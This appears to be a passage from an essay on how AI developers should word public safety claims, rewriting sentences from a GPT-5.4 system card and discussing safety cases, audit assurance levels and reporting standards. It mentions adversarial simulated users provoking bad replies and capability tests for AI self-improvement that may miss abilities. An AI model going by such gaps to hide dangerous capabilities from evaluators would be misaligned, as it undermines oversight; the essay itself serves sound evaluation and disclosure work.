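The GPT-5.4 system card is more careful than most advertising, but some of its sentences could mislead a reader who saw them alone. By OpenAI's estimate, "99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking outputs will not violate our harassment policy", a figure that leaves out the company's other safeguards. Under the proposed scheme, the sentence might read:

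> We estimate that GPT-5.4 Thinking would break our harassment policy in about 470 of every million replies if people used it as they recently used GPT-5.2 Thinking. The 95 per cent interval is x to y. We made the estimate ourselves before release, using an automated grader to label the replies. Our other safeguards should lower the rate. The estimate no longer applies once we change the model or its instructions.

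The original figure implies 466 violations per million replies. At that rate, a service that sent 100 million replies a day would send about 46,600 that broke the policy, unless another safeguard caught them. Few readers will realise this from "99.9534%". Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating such a figure both ways, which here means giving the violation rate as well as the compliance rate, because people react worse to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

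The four decimal places also suggest more precision than the method provides. If OpenAI had graded a simple random sample of 100,000 replies and flagged 47, the 95 per cent interval would be about 345 to 625 per million. The method also has its own errors. OpenAI later found a median error of 1.5-fold for such forecasts, which would put the true rate at about 310 or 700 per million. "About 470" is as precise as the evidence allows, and "about 500" would be almost as good.

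Another sentence compares versions: "Across all dynamic mental health evaluations, gpt-5.4-thinking outperforms previous models." In these tests, simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw bad replies from it. The conversations change in response to what the model writes, so two versions don't face identical cases, and a case-by-case regression test is impossible. The right form is an observed rate for each version:

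> In simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, x per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's messages complied with our policies, compared with y per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is a to b. We designed the simulated users to provoke bad replies, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI should also say whether it has checked that results with simulated users predict results with real ones. It should report the share of conversations that contain a violation, because the share of messages that break the policy can look reassuringly low when conversations are long. If 1 per cent of messages break the policy and violations are independent, about 26 per cent of 30-message conversations will contain at least one.

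The hardest sentence to rewrite concerns AI self-improvement, one of the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks. The card says that tests of the final model indicate it "does not have a plausible chance of reaching a High threshold". This combines a test result with a judgement about what the result means, and "plausible" could mean a chance of 1 per cent to one reader and 20 per cent to another. ODNI's rules suggest separating the parts:

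> The final version of GPT-5.4 Thinking scored x on our tests of AI self-improvement. We would expect a model at our High threshold to score at least y. We put the chance that this model has reached the threshold at less than z per cent. We have moderate confidence in that judgement, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that our tests missed.

OpenAI would have to supply the figures and its own level of confidence. No calculation can produce z, and OpenAI might object for that reason. But the original sentence also expresses a probability, and a number would let outsiders compare the judgement with later evidence.

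### Safety cases, assurance levels and reporting standards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format of claims, evidence and arguments connecting the two. The chatbot firm's main claim might be that the chatbot is acceptably safe for adults who write in English. Narrower claims about particular hazards would come below it, each with its own evidence.

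The wording scheme applies best to these narrower claims. It can stop the firm from writing "resists attacks" when it has only rerun 40 old ones, but it can't show that the narrower claims add up to the main one. The argument in a safety case is meant to show that. Lee and colleagues also note that AI has no standard vocabulary for such claims, so one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different to another team. They propose categories for claims, arguments and evidence, and deliberately let the categories overlap. That flexibility suits a long safety case, but a single public sentence needs stricter limits.

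Assurance levels describe how far an audit relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four for frontier AI. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced companies to reach this level soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

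A high assurance level doesn't make a claim support more than it states. An auditor with complete access could confirm that the firm's tests cover 17 of 20 hazards, and readers still wouldn't know whether the chatbot passes those tests. The assurance level belongs in the scheme's detail on the tester's independence.

Under STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that began with chemical and biological tests, model reports should include enough detail for outsiders to judge how rigorous a test was. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring such documents in eight categories, with the most weight on safeguards and the risk that remains after them. It scores the quality of the documentation separately from confidence in the evidence, because a clear document can rest on tests that nobody outside the company is allowed to see.

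These standards call for many of the same details as the nine above. But a company could disclose every detail in an appendix and still put "validated" in the headline. The wording scheme is mainly about the headline, and readers will need the appendix to check the headline's claim.

### Objections

The experiments largely support the objection that readers skip qualifications. Most people didn't open the linked table. When Santesso and colleagues tested sentences that hedged both the size and the importance of an effect, 45 to 50 per cent of respondents found them unacceptable, and some said so many qualifying words could be confusing. A claim with all nine details in one sentence would be worse.

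The public sentence should therefore be short and state the property, the rate and the population, with the other details directly below. The firm could write, "About 12 in 10,000 replies to our English-speaking customers encourage self-harm or explain how to do it (range 6 to 21)." The sentence should also include any other detail if leaving it out would change what a buyer concludes. The firm can test this by showing the sentence alone to a few dozen customers and asking what they think it promises. The FTC's old guide recommends similar evidence of how consumers interpret an advertisement.

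Developers may also exploit the categories. A firm could merge its untested hazards with tested ones, narrow its definition of harassment until the rate falls, or test only its quietest customers. It could also advertise with the phrase "validated for" after a study in which the predictions were usually wrong by a factor of ten. The scheme can't prevent this, but it does require the firm to state the list, definition, population or error behind its claim, so a competitor or journalist can object. A stronger remedy is to let someone else make these choices, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, not just check the ones a company has selected.

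The most serious objection to cautious wording is that it may discourage disclosure. A company that publishes a rate of 466 violations per million can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing and calls its product safe. If careful companies lose customers this way, they may stop publishing rates.

Precise wording can still be confident. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. "The filter reduced harmful replies by 40 per cent in a randomised trial" is a stronger advertisement than "designed with safety in mind". Juanchich and colleagues' results also suggest that a number can sound better supported than a vague word such as "unlikely".

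A company that makes no safety claim needs no evidence, and wording alone won't remove that advantage. In the US, the FTC's rule gives some protection against competitors' unsupported claims, because it requires a reasonable basis for any objective safety claim. To reach companies that make no claim, large customers and regulators would have to demand the same nine details from every seller.
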